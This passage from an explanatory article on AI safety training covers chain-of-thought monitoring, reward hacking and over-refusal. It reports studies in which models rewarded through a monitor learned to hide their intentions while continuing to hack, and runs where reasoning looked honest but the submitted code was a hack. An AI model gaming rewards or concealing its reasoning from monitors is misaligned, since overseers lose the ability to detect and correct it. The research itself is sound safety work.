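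Takehi and colleagues trained no models, so they can't say whether rewards for image or tool use made the problem worse. A useful test would train one model in stages on text, image and tool rewards and measure both harmful answers and needless refusals after each stage, much as Nemotron-Cascade's developers measured capabilities. Image generators need separate tests because most of their rewards measure how well a picture matches the prompt and how good it looks. A generator that became more likely to draw dangerous content when prompted could score higher on both.

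### Why OpenAI's graders don't see the chain of thought

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before answering, and developers can read it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says that its automated graders don't read the chain of thought or penalize plans to cheat in it, because penalizing bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them.

The main evidence is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught far more reward hacking in coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. When the team made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the policy learned to hide its intentions and kept hacking. A reward for honest-looking thoughts can thus be exploited like any other learned reward, and exploiting it also removes the evidence developers would use to detect the hacking.

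But a chain of thought can become misleading even if it isn't graded. If the grader sees only the answer, GRPO still reinforces every token in a successful rollout, including any excuse that led to the answer. Khursheed and colleagues didn't grade the chain of thought, yet monitors caught a smaller share of hacks from their constitution-trained models than from gpt-oss-20b.

A KL penalty meant to preserve safety may also make the model's reasoning less informative, and so make misconduct harder to see. In Golechha and colleagues' runs with the larger Olmo model, the model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack when the penalty was stronger. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the reference model's style while the reward changed the final code.

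*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* also departs from OpenAI's practice, by rewarding harmful exploration. This gives the policy no incentive to hide harmful thoughts, but a monitor could no longer treat those thoughts as a warning, because the model would write them whether or not it was going to act on them.
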